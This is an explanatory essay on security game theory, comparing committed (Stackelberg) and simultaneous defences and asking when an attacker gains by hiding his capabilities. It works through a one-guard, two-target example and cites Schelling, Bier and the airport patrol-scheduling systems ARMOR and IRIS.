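# When an attacker can deceive a defender: order of moves, commitment and hidden capabilities

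## What does it mean to commit first, to move at the same time, and to deceive a defender?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One branch, the theory of security games, studies a defender who has too few guards or inspectors to protect every place and an attacker who decides where to strike. Each has to take the other's thinking into account. Economists, computer scientists and military scholars have all worked on versions of this problem.

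The defender rarely knows exactly what kind of attacker she faces. He may have skills she has never seen, or value a target she considers minor, and he has an obvious motive to hide this or mislead her about it. Whether he gains from doing so depends largely on who settles on a plan first and what each side has seen of the other by then.

### One guard, two targets

*A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) defines a game by its players, the actions open to each and what each wants. A solution is a separate description of what the players will do, assuming that they pursue definite aims and take account of each other's likely behaviour. Payoffs are numbers that record how much each player wants each outcome.

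*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. One guard has to protect two targets, A and B, and the attacker picks one to attack. If the guard is there, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses anything. Otherwise the defender loses 1, whichever target is hit, and the attacker's gain depends on his type. A strong attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and a weak attacker gains 1 at either. For example, A might contain a safe that only the strong attacker knows how to open.

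The attacker's type is everything about him that affects his choice and that the defender does not know. Gan and colleagues define it more narrowly, as his full list of payoffs, but that list can reflect capabilities fairly easily. In the guard game, an attacker who knows how to open the safe gains 3 where another attacker would gain 1.

The defender could post the guard at A every night. This is a pure strategy, and a poor one against anyone who can watch the building. She could instead use a mixed strategy, choosing where to post the guard at random each evening with probabilities she sets in advance. A target's coverage is the probability that it is guarded. If A has coverage *c*, an attack there succeeds with probability 1 − *c*, so the strong attacker expects to gain 3(1 − *c*) and the defender expects to lose 1 − *c*. The attacker's best response to a given coverage is to attack the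 target with the larger expected gain.

When an attacker strikes a target, more protection there always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, treat this as the key property of a class of games that includes the models behind police patrols at Los Angeles airport and the assignment of US air marshals to flights. The two sides' interests need not be exact opposites. Here, losing A is no worse for the defender than losing B, but the strong attacker values A three times as much as B.

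### Moving at the same time

In game theory, decisions can be simultaneous even if they are made at different times. Osborne and Rubinstein call decisions simultaneous when each player chooses a plan with no information about the plan any other player has chosen. If the defender settles her coverage in January and the attacker picks his target in March without having learned anything about it, the game is still simultaneous.

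In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined two people bargaining by post, under a custom that binds each to an offer from the moment they sign it. The other person learns of the offer only when the letter arrives. Signing first is therefore no advantage in itself, because the other person may sign an incompatible offer before learning of the first, leaving both bound.

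The standard solution for simultaneous games is Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, justifies it by arguing that if everybody believed any other forecast of the players' behavior, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so they could not all go on believing it. Many games have several equilibria, and this argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

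### Commitment

The economists who first worked out what changes when one side sees the other's choice were thinking about firms. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published *Market Structure and Equilibrium* in 1934 (English translation 2011). Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit him with first showing that a player can gain by committing to an action before others can act.

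Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total that both produce. If each chooses its output without seeing the other's, the Nash equilibrium has each firm making 4 units and earning 16. Now suppose one firm, the leader, fixes its output first and the other sees it. Whatever quantity *q* the leader picks, the follower does best with (12 − *q*)/2. *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* derives this rule in its general form. Knowing the rule, the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes 3. The profit per unit is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. Seeing the leader's output first leaves the follower worse off than when neither firm could see the other's choice. Von Stackelberg doubted that such an arrangement would last, because neither firm wants to be the follower and the one that gave way will sooner or later try again to lead.

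Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn 20.25 by making 4.5 units, rather than 18 by making 6. A follower who suspected that the leader could still cut back would have no reason to limit himself to 3. The leader's advantage comes from being unable to change course and from the follower knowing this, so moving earlier gives no advantage by itself.

Schelling described the tactic in general terms as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will stop at $16,000. The buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes his claim true, and the seller can check it. The tactic fails if the seller never hears of the bet, or if he can find the third party and offer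 him something to release the buyer from it.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the book in which Schelling reprinted the essay, equates the power to commit with having the first move. The commitment changes the other player's expectations so that he chooses as the committed player hoped, though he remains physically free to do otherwise. On Huck and Müller's reading of Schelling, the commitment must be irreversible and the rival must reliably learn of it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) requires the same of any Stackelberg game, meaning one in which a leader commits first and a follower observes this and responds. If the leader would gain by going back on an announcement, the follower will realize this and ignore it.

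Myerson gives Schelling much of the credit for making game theorists take timing and information seriously. John von Neumann had argued in 1928 that any game could be reduced to a single round in which the players choose complete plans simultaneously, but this reduction tends to hide the role of timing and information. Myerson traces later work to Schelling's influence, including John Harsanyi's 1967–68 theory of games with incomplete information, which gave economists a way to analyse players who are unsure of each other's type.

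In a Stackelberg security game, the defender leads by committing to a coverage. The attacker watches long enough to work out the probabilities, then attacks the target that is best for him. He must not see where the guard is on the night he attacks. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomly choosing a pure strategy to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the result of the draw, so randomizing doesn't help the leader. In the guard game, an attacker who can see the guard's position always goes to the other target, and the defender loses 1 each time.

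Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the two players in a Stackelberg game need different knowledge. The attacker needs to know only the defender's coverage, not what she values, while the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs because she has to predict his response to each coverage she might choose.

### Solving the guard game

Suppose the defender knows that she faces the strong attacker, and let *a* be the coverage of A. Leaving the guard idle would not help her, so the coverage of B is 1 − *a*. An attack on A is then worth 3(1 − *a*) to the attacker. An attack on B is worth *a*, because B is unguarded whenever the guard is at A.

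As long as *a* is below 3/4, A is the better target for him. For example, at *a* = 1/2, A is worth 1.5 to him and B only 0.5. When he attacks A, the defender expects to lose 1 − *a*, so she can reduce her loss by raising *a* until both targets are worth the same to him. This happens when 3(1 − *a*) = *a*, which gives *a* = 3/4. If she raises *a* further, he switches to B, which has little protection, and her expected loss jumps to more than 3/4. Her best commitment is therefore 3/4 at A and 1/4 at B. He attacks A and meets the guard three times out of four. Her payoff is −1/4, and his is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4.

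That last step assumes that the attacker breaks a tie in the defender's favour. At exactly 3/4, A and B are each worth 3/4 to him, so he is indifferent, and the calculation has him choose A. If he chose B, the defender would lose 3/4 instead of 1/4. This convention is part of the definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the leader's best commitment when the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The usual defence of the convention is that the defender can make him strictly prefer A with a tiny change in coverage. If she covers A with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.26, A is worth 0.78 to him and B is worth 0.74, and her loss rises only from 0.25 to 0.26.

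The defence works if she has his payoffs right. If a successful attack on A is really worth 2.8 to him, then under the adjusted coverage A is worth about 0.73 and B is still worth 0.74, so he attacks B and her loss nearly triples. This problem is not specific to these numbers. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that in Stackelberg games where the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, unique and either pure, or mixed and unstable. A defender who randomises in this way therefore relies heavily on her beliefs about the attacker.

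To the weak attacker, A is worth 1 − *a* and B is worth *a*, and the defender loses whatever he gains. He attacks the more valuable target, so she minimises the larger value by setting *a* = 1/2. Her payoff is then −1/2 and his is 1/2. She does worse than against the strong attacker because the weak one has no preferred target. The strong attacker's preference for A makes him predictable, so she can put most of her protection where she knows he will attack.

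She might also arrive at the half-and-half defence without knowing anything about the attacker. Suppose she wants the best result that she can guarantee whatever he turns out to want. For each coverage she finds the target where an attack would hurt her most, and she then picks the coverage whose worst case is least bad:

max over *a* of min{ −(1 − *a*), −*a* }

Her guaranteed payoff is highest at *a* = 1/2, where it is −1/2, so this is her maximin strategy. It matches her best commitment against the weak attacker because that game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer explains that in two-player zero-sum games, a player's best mixed commitments, maximin strategies and Nash equilibrium strategies are the same, a result based on von Neumann's minimax theorem. The strong attacker's game is not zero-sum, and the maximin strategy gives the defender 1/4 less than the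 commitment she would choose if she knew his type.

### Exploiting a defence and shaping it

Put each of the two defences in front of each attacker, and let him choose his target freely:

| Coverage of A and B | Strong attacker | Weak attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | attacks A (tie broken in her favour), gains 3/4; defender loses 1/4 | attacks B, gains 3/4; defender loses 3/4 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | attacks A, gains 3/2; defender loses 1/2 | attacks either, gains 1/2; defender loses 1/2 |

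The strong attacker would much rather face the half-and-half defence, which doubles his gain from 3/4 to 3/2 and also doubles the defender's loss. She would choose it if she mistook him for weak, and Gan and colleagues build their first example of manipulation on that mistake. The weak attacker would benefit from the opposite mistake. A defender who thinks he is strong removes most of B's protection, so he can gain 3/4 there instead of 1/2.

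An attacker can take advantage of a defender in two ways. He can study the defence she has chosen and attack where it suits him. Every attacker in the table does this, and it doesn't deceive the defender, because she chose her coverage expecting it. He can also influence which defence she chooses by giving her a false idea of his type, and only this deceives her. In the table, the attacker picks his target within whichever row the defender has chosen, and he deceives her by getting her to choose the other row.

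An attacker can profit from a secret with or without deceiving the defender. Suppose the defender has never imagined anyone opening the safe at A, and covers the two targets equally. The strong attacker breaks in and does very well. If she would have chosen equal coverage whatever he did or hid, he profited from her ignorance but did not cause her choice. But he deceived her if she was watching for signs of strength and he hid them.

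Schelling distinguished a buyer who lies to the seller about his income from the buyer with the $5,000 bet, who changes his own incentives and can then tell the truth about them. He doubted that words like "bluffing" properly described the second tactic. A defender who commits to a coverage and lets the attacker see it is like the buyer with the bet. A strong attacker who wants to pass for weak is like the buyer who lies, and his task is harder because a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one. Talk alone will seldom convince the defender. Schelling argued in the 1960 book that moves have a value as evidence that speech lacks, because they can involve visible sacrifices or close off later options, though a player can still design them to mislead. A strong attacker hoping for the half-and-half defence would do better to let the defender see him go for B, on an occasion when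 a strong attacker would have gone for A, than to tell her that he is weak.

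## Why does hiding capabilities gain nothing once the defence is fixed?

A trip to B helps a strong attacker pass for weak only if the defender sees it while she can still change her coverage. Once her coverage is final, she will post the guard with the same probabilities however well he disguises himself. The argument for this is short, and most of the difficulty lies in knowing when it applies.

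### The argument

Let *K* be everything the defender knows when she makes her final choice. Her coverage can depend only on *K*. Suppose the attacker cannot alter *K*. Then she chooses the same coverage, *c*, whatever he does or hides.

Once the defence *c* is fixed, an attacker gains the most by attacking whichever target is worth most to his type against *c*. A disguise doesn't change *c*, so it can't raise this maximum. It lowers his gain if it costs him money or if he has to attack a worse target to maintain it. He therefore does best to choose the attack he would have chosen without considering deception. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala note in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that a follower in this position never has a reason to randomise, because he "effectively faces a single-agent decision problem".

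Hiding capabilities gains nothing against a fixed defence, even if the defender chose it badly. If she copied her coverage from a manual written for another building, a disguise would still not help the attacker. The order of events in time doesn't matter either, only what she has seen when she chooses. Korzhyk and colleagues use the same idea in a model where chance decides whether the attacker can observe the defender's commitment. Because the defender never sees the result, it makes no difference whether chance moves before or after her.

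### Choosing a defence for an attacker of unknown type

The defender still has to pick *c* without knowing whom she faces. For each coverage she might choose, she can work out which target each type would attack and what that attack would cost her. She then weights these results by how likely she thinks each type is, and commits to the coverage with the best total:

max over *c* of Σ *P*(θ) · *U*(*c*, BR(θ, *c*))

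The sum runs over the attacker's possible types θ. *P*(θ) is the defender's prior, the probability she gives to type θ before seeing any evidence from him. BR(θ, *c*) is the target that type θ attacks when he faces *c*, with ties broken in her favour, and *U* is her expected payoff from that attack.

In the guard game, let *q* be the probability she gives to the strong type, and *a* the coverage of A as before. As long as *a* is below 1/2, both types attack A and she loses 1 − *a*, so she should raise *a* at least to 1/2. If *a* is above 3/4, both types attack B and she loses more than 3/4, which is worse than the half-and-half defence. Between 1/2 and 3/4 the strong attacker goes to A and the weak one to B, and her expected payoff is

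−*q*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*)*a* = −*q* + (2*q* − 1)*a*

Her payoff is linear in *a*. If *q* is above 1/2, it rises with *a*, so she chooses *a* = 3/4 and gets −3/4 + *q*/2. If *q* is below 1/2, it falls as *a* rises, so she stays at *a* = 1/2 and gets −1/2.

Suppose *q* = 0.8. The defender commits to 3/4 at A and 1/4 at B, and her expected payoff is −0.35, compared with −0.5 for the half-and-half defence. A strong attacker now gets 3/4 from either target, so he gains nothing by attacking B as a weak attacker would. If she has trimmed A's coverage to 0.74 to break the tie, attacking B gets him 0.04 less than attacking A. Whether or not he hides his strength, he can't get the 3/2 he would have gained against the half-and-half defence.

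Letchford and colleagues credit Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) with the basic results on how hard these games are to solve. Against a single known type, the leader can find her best commitment quickly by solving one linear program for each action the follower might take. With several possible types the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the game grows. One source of difficulty is the number of ways the types might respond, which rises from four with two types and two targets to ten billion with ten of each. Exact methods can still solve practical cases, and the system that places checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport uses one of them.

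The defender also needs a way to arrive at her probabilities. In adversarial risk analysis, which grew out of decision theory, she describes her uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs as a probability distribution. She draws many imaginary attackers from it, works out the best attack for each and counts how often each target is chosen. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the attacker sees the defence before acting, this method leads the defender to the same choice as averaging over attacker types.

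Some defenders divide a budget among targets instead of placing a single guard. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, discusses the policy lessons of a model that Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) present formally in a paper of the same title. Spending more on a target makes an attack there less likely to succeed. The attacker sees what the defender has spent, multiplies each target's value to him by the chance of success, and attacks where the product is largest. The defender knows only a probability distribution over those values. Because she can divide her money as finely as she likes, she doesn't need to randomise. When she comes to think an attack on one target is more likely, she shifts resources towards it, whereas in the guard game her defence doesn't change until *q* crosses 1/2.

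### When the argument applies

The argument depends on the premise that nothing the attacker does can change what the defender knows when she chooses. In practice, this requires several conditions, and the guard game shows what goes wrong when any one of them is missing.

Her choice has to be irrevocable. Suppose that she settles on 3/4 at A in January, with *q* = 0.8, but will review the plan in June. In the spring she notices that the attacker seems to own only simple tools. She reckons that every weak attacker would look like this, and that one strong attacker in five would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her a new *q* of

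(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.44

This is her posterior belief, the probability she holds after seeing the evidence. It is below 1/2, so in June she switches to the half-and-half defence. A strong attacker who hid his better tools thereby doubles his gain, from 3/4 to 3/2. The January plan was only a draft, and the argument depends on the choice she makes in June.

The freedom to revise gains the defender little here. If the sign is as reliable as she thinks, using it improves her expected payoff from −0.35 to −0.34, and even a perfect test of the attacker's type would improve it by only 0.05. If every strong attacker hides his tools and she trusts the sign, she uses the half-and-half defence every time and her payoff is −0.5.

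Committing to a defence rules out deception only if the attacker has sent no signal before the guard's employer chooses, or none that she uses. If he showed her the simple tools in December, binding herself in January doesn't help. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) separates the two situations for someone defending a computer network against a user who may be an attacker or may be legitimate. Without a signal, the network's defender averages over the user's possible types using her prior probabilities. In a signaling game, the user acts first, and she averages using probabilities that depend on what she saw him do. The paper describes hackers who launch "sacrificial attacks" so that a defender who repels them will think the danger has passed. A defender who sees a signal isn't always fooled by it. If the guard's employer expects every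 strong attacker to hide his tools, simple tools are equally likely from both types, and *q* stays at 0.8.

This result also requires that the attacker and defender meet only once. Suppose the same attacker will return and the defender infers his strength from the target he hits. Her first coverage is 0.74 at A and 0.26 at B, so only a weak attacker would prefer B. A strong attacker who hits B anyway gives up 0.04. If she concludes that he is weak, *q* falls to zero, she covers the targets equally, and next time he gains 1.5 instead of 0.78. Letchford and colleagues, who study how a leader can learn the follower's payoffs from his responses, rule this out by assuming that either a new follower arrives in every round or the follower cares only about the present round.

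The last condition is that the attacker did not influence the evidence behind the defender's prior of 0.8. If he did, he may get the defence he wants even though she moves first and never revises her choice. Suppose she estimates *q* from a file of old burglaries, and he has kept the safe-breaking ones out of it. If the file lowers her estimate to 0.4, she commits to the half-and-half defence and he gains 3/2. If it lowers her estimate only to 0.6, he gains nothing, because her coverage is the same at 0.6 as at 0.8. In Bier's model a smaller distortion could help him, since the defender's spending responds to smaller changes in her beliefs.

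Some evidence is harder for an attacker to tamper with. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the example of a ranger who protects two conservation areas from a poacher. The poacher's potential gain depends on the black-market prices of wildlife products, and the ranger can form her prior by surveying past prices, which a single poacher probably has little influence over. Banks and colleagues suggest that a defender facing an opponent who doesn't reason strategically forecast his actions from historical data or expert opinion. But a strategic opponent may have shaped the history, and the experts may have learned from it.

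### What can still go wrong

A defender can be wrong even when nobody has deceived her. At *q* = 0.8 she expects to face a weak attacker one time in five, and when she does, he gains 3/4 at the thinly guarded B. At *q* = 0.3 the strong attacker benefits from her error, gaining 3/2 without misleading her.

If the defender always knew the attacker's type, she would lose 1/4 to each strong attacker and 1/2 to each weak one, for an average payoff of −1/2 + *q*/4. This improves on her best commitment under uncertainty by *q*/4 when *q* is below 1/2 and by (1 − *q*)/4 when it is above. Knowing his type is worth most to her at *q* = 1/2, where she gains 1/8. Bier cites an earlier suggestion that intelligence about attackers may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks. But gathering intelligence also gives the attacker a chance to affect what she knows.

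In the model, an attacker also has an opportunity cost, which includes the resources he would use up and the retaliation he might face, and he attacks only if some target is worth more to him than that. Bier's example of a mistaken belief is from the period before September 11, 2001. Bier suggests that the attacks can be read as revealing that al-Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than people had believed, after which spending on defence rose sharply. On this reading, al-Qaeda need not have misled anyone about its costs.

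A fixed defence also doesn't stop the attacker from going wherever it is weakest. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but costs so much that only buildings of more than 100 storeys get it. If attackers moved on to buildings of 99 storeys, society would be hardly any safer. In practice, Bier thinks that measures to secure the US mail may well have shifted some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express.

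A defender can foresee this and plan for it. Bier finds that a target can be too secure, so that the defender would do better to throw resources away than to keep them there. In a variant of the guard game, the guard can reach B on only one night in ten and stands at A on the other nine. B is worth 0.9 to either attacker and A is worth at most 0.3, so both types attack B and the defender loses 0.9. If she gives the guard two of the nine nights off, A's coverage falls to 0.7 and A becomes worth 0.9 to the strong attacker, the same as B. If he breaks the tie in her favour, he attacks A and she loses only 0.3. The weak attacker still attacks B. When the attacker is strong with probability *q* = 0.8, the nights off reduce her expected loss from 0.9 to 0.42.

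The defender can sometimes do better than using one coverage for all types. In the poaching example, the ranger thinks the two types of poacher are equally likely, and her best single patrol plan has an expected payoff of 0. Gan and colleagues show that if she can observe the poacher's behaviour before she patrols, she can raise this to 0.2475 by committing in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a defence to each type she might infer. She has to design the rule so that neither type gains by imitating the other, or she will be open to deception again.

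### Threats and response rules

So far the attacker has had no influence because he only responds. He could regain it by committing, before the defender chooses, to a rule for how he will respond. Suppose she knows he is strong, and he tells her that he will attack B if A's coverage is above 1/2 and A otherwise. If she believes him, she no longer wants to cover A with probability 3/4, because he would attack B and she would lose 3/4. Her best choice is now to cover A with probability 1/2, and he attacks A and gains 3/2.

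The attacker has told the defender nothing false about his type. A weak attacker would follow the same rule out of self-interest, and a strong attacker who is truly bound to it gets the defence meant for a weak one. He can't do better with any other rule, because the half-and-half defence guarantees that she loses no more than 1/2, and he never gains more than three times what she loses.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a general recipe for such rules in games with two players. The player who will act second picks the outcome he likes best and threatens to respond to any other move in the way that hurts the first player most. If even this would not make her comply, he tries his next-best outcome, and so on. In one of their examples, the first player can choose top or bottom and the second can choose left or right:

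| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff. Without commitments, the second player answers either move with left, so the first player picks top and both get 2. If the second player can commit to answering top with right and bottom with left, the first player gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom. She picks bottom, and he gets 3. Harrenstein and colleagues point out that the players make these commitments in the reverse of the order in which they act. An attacker who has committed to a response rule is therefore the first mover in terms of commitment.

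Unless something binds the attacker to the rule, it is an empty threat. Suppose the defender ignores it and covers A with probability 0.6. A is then worth 1.2 to the strong attacker and B only 0.6, so carrying out the threat would halve his gain. Since her coverage is already final, he would get nothing in return. She can work this out beforehand, so she has no reason to give way.

Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction. They start from the last decision, work out what the player would want to do there, and use the answer to solve the decision before it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, applies it to a crisis between two states. The first decides whether to escalate, and the second sees this and decides whether to escalate too. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only the first does, it gets 1 and the second gets −1. The second state might threaten to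 escalate whatever happens, and if the first believed this, it would hold back. That is a Nash equilibrium, because the second state never has to carry out its threat. But once the first state has escalated, the second prefers −1 to −5 and will back down. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to be best responses to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.

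Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, recommends adding a commitment to the game as an earlier move if the player can bind himself. In one example, a plaintiff would spend more on a trial than he expects to win, so his threat to go to trial isn't credible and the defendant refuses to settle. If he pays his lawyer in advance, with no refund, going to trial costs him nothing more and the threat becomes credible. The defendant may then pay him to settle, even though his case is no stronger.

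It is harder to see how an attacker in a security game could do this. The strong attacker might visibly destroy the equipment that opens the safe. He would then face the half-and-half defence, but he would now be weak and gain only 1/2 from it, less than the 3/4 he could have had by staying strong. Schelling described the same problem in the house sale. A buyer who wants the house because it is near his business could move the business to prove that the house is now worth less to him, but he would be no better off than if he had paid the full price. The attacker needs to commit to a choice of target while keeping the ability that makes A valuable. Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was a powerful way to commit, and sometimes the only one, but it works only if others can see both the pledge and whether the person kept it, which would be difficult for a burglar to arrange.

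An attacker who truly prefers well-defended targets would willingly carry out a threat to attack one. Bier mentions hackers who enjoy the challenge of breaking into the most secure systems, but leaves them out of the model because their preferences depend on the defence itself. A defender who thinks such a hacker may exist can treat him as one more type of attacker, with his own probability and best response.

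The defender must also learn the attacker's rule before she chooses. Schelling observed that the side known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, because nobody can deter it from making its own commitment. If the defender has already fixed A's coverage at 0.74 when the strong attacker commits to his rule, he has to attack B, where he gains 0.74 instead of 0.78, and she loses 0.74 instead of 0.26.

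## What changes when neither side sees the other's choice?

So far the attacker has known the coverage before picking a target. Now suppose he can't learn it, because the guard's movements are too hard to watch or he has no time to watch them. The defender can still choose her coverage in January and commit to it. But a commitment works by changing what the other side does, and this attacker will do the same thing whatever she commits to.

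### What the defender loses

Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the loss with a game that has nothing to do with guards. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever he does, she gets 1 more from *a* than from *b*, so if neither can see the other's choice, she plays *a*. He works this out and plays *c*, and she gets 1. The only Nash equilibrium is (*a*, *c*).

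If she can commit to *b* and let him see it, he prefers *d* and she gets 2. She does even better by committing to play *a* and *b* with equal probability. Both columns are then worth 1/2 to him, and if he breaks the tie in her favour, he plays *d* and she gets 2.5 on average. She could promise the same mix in the simultaneous game, but he would have no reason to believe her, because he can't see her choice and she would gain by always playing *a* once he had settled on *d*.

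In the guard game, suppose the defender knows that the attacker is strong, and that he attacks A with probability *p*. As before, *a* is the coverage of A. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − *a* and an attack on B with probability *a*, so her expected payoff is

−*p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*a* = −*p* + (2*p* − 1)*a*

If *p* is above 1/2, she should keep the guard at A every night, but then he would rather attack B. If *p* is below 1/2, she should keep the guard at B, but then he would rather attack A. In equilibrium *p* must therefore be 1/2. He is willing to split his attacks evenly only if both targets give him the same expected payoff, which again requires 3(1 − *a*) = *a*, or *a* = 3/4.

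The defender's coverage is the same as when the attacker could see it, and he still gains 3/4. Her payoff falls from −1/4 to −1/2 because he now goes to the thinly protected B half the time. When he could see the coverage, she could reliably draw him to A by trimming its share to 0.74. An attacker who can't see the coverage doesn't respond to the trimming. She also can't count on him to choose A anyway, because she would then post the guard there every night, and he would foresee that and choose B.

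The defender could have had −1/2 without this reasoning, because the half-and-half defence guarantees it against every attacker. But that defence isn't an equilibrium against the strong attacker, because if he expected it he would always attack A, and she would then want to keep the guard at A all the time.

The loss can be much larger. In the variant where the guard can reach B on only one night in ten, giving him two nights off reduced the defender's loss to a strong attacker from 0.9 to 0.3, because it made A tempting enough to draw the attack. If the attacker can't see the guard's rota, the nights off achieve nothing. As long as there is any chance of an attack on A, the defender would rather have the guard there than at home. The attacker expects this and attacks B, so the defender loses 0.9.

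### Does moving at the same time allow deception?

A defender who can't display her commitment isn't necessarily open to deception. In the guard game, suppose the attacker is strong with probability *q*, and the two sides meet once, with no earlier contact. He has had no opportunity to change what she knows. The argument that hiding gains nothing against a fixed defence doesn't require the attacker to see the defence, so it applies here too.

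Her payoff has the same form as before, except that *p* is now the overall chance of an attack on A, averaged over the two types. In equilibrium it must again be 1/2:

- If *q* is above 1/2, she covers A with probability 3/4. A weak attacker goes to B, and a strong one divides his attacks so that half of all attacks fall on A. At *q* = 0.8 he attacks A with probability 0.625, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.
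- If *q* is below 1/2, she covers the targets equally. A strong attacker goes to A, and a weak one, who is now indifferent, makes up the balance. At *q* = 0.3 he attacks A two times in seven.

The coverage switches at *q* = 1/2, as it did when the attacker could see it. The defender's payoff is −1/2 at every value of *q*. At *q* = 0.8 a visible commitment would have given her −0.35, so she loses 0.15, but deception isn't the cause. Below *q* = 1/2 she loses nothing compared with a visible commitment.

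If anything, being unable to observe the defence makes the attacker's choice harder. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't see the coverage has to know the defender's payoffs to predict it. In this version he must also know her estimate of *q*. A weak attacker who wrongly expects the half-and-half defence might choose A and gain 1/4, when B would have given him 3/4.

Now let the defender see something before she decides. Her estimate of *q* is 0.4, and the day before she sets the coverage she notices the attacker unloading a heavy drill. She reckons that every strong attacker would own one, and one weak attacker in five. Bayes' rule gives

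0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77

The defender raises her coverage of A to 3/4. But the attacker is weak and only borrowed the drill. He attacks B and gains 3/4 instead of 1/2, and her loss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Neither saw the other's choice, so they still chose coverage and target simultaneously. Her loss rose because she mistook him for a strong attacker when she saw the drill.

A strong attacker can use the same opening to pass as weak and, as before, double his gain. In this game, the deception doesn't increase the defender's loss. The half-and-half defence fixes her loss at 1/2, and she was already losing that much because she had no visible commitment.

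A defender is therefore exposed to deception when the attacker can do something visible before her choice is final, whether or not he will later see her coverage. Simultaneous moves alone don't expose her, but situations that people call simultaneous usually give the attacker this chance, because attacks take time to prepare and a defender who is still deciding will look at whatever she can see. Feints work by giving her something misleading to see during that time. A defender who commits publicly can still be deceived if she has to commit repeatedly. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example in which an adversary misleads a defender round after round by controlling the past attacks from which she estimates future ones.

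### Checkpoints and air marshals

Security agencies had a practical reason to ask which of the two games they were playing. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two programs that draw up random schedules. The police at Los Angeles airport began using the first, ARMOR, in August 2007. It chooses which inbound roads get a checkpoint and which of the eight terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. By January 2009, officers at these checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. The second program, IRIS, assigns undercover air marshals to flights. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began a trial of it in October 2009.

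Both programs treat the defender as the leader in a Stackelberg game. Experts supply four payoffs for each target: what an attack is worth to each side if the target is protected and if it isn't. ARMOR also allows for several types of attacker. If the police think they face a well-financed, hard-core group with probability 20 percent and amateurs with probability 80 percent, they can enter those probabilities. Supplying payoffs was harder for flights because there were so many. In one test on real data, a week's 2,571 flights would have required 10,284 payoffs. Experts scored general features of flights instead, which took 114 entries regardless of the number of flights.

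Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications* (2009), justify the Stackelberg model by noting that terrorist organisations carry out extensive surveillance and plan at length. They also report that, according to the police, arrests for drugs and concealed firearms rose after the airport began using ARMOR. That is weak evidence about terrorists, and they acknowledge that controlled experiments are often impossible in a working airport.

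The airport's commitment was never absolute. Jain and colleagues explain that officers who receive intelligence about a likely attack can change the next schedule by raising the target's value in the program or changing the probabilities of the attacker types. An attacker who planted false intelligence could therefore move the checkpoints, even if the police then followed the schedule exactly.

Korzhyk and colleagues worried instead that, because air marshals travel undercover, an attacker without an inside source may decide that learning their schedule isn't worth the effort. If so, the agency is in a simultaneous game, and a schedule designed for an observant attacker might be the wrong one.

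### When the same coverage works in both games

Nothing changes for the checkpoints. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a security game with a single attack, the best coverage to commit to is also an equilibrium coverage in the simultaneous game, provided that any unit that can protect a group of targets at once can also protect any smaller selection from that group. Each checkpoint covers one road, so the condition holds. The same is true of the guard, which is why his coverage of A stayed at 3/4.

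The proof begins with the simultaneous game, where the defender's equilibrium coverages are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available gain. In the guard game, a strong attacker can get the larger of 3(1 − *a*) and *a*, which is smallest at *a* = 3/4. The defender's own losses don't affect these coverages. If a successful attack on A cost her 10 instead of 1, she would still cover it with probability 3/4, and the attacker would respond by attacking A only one time in eleven.

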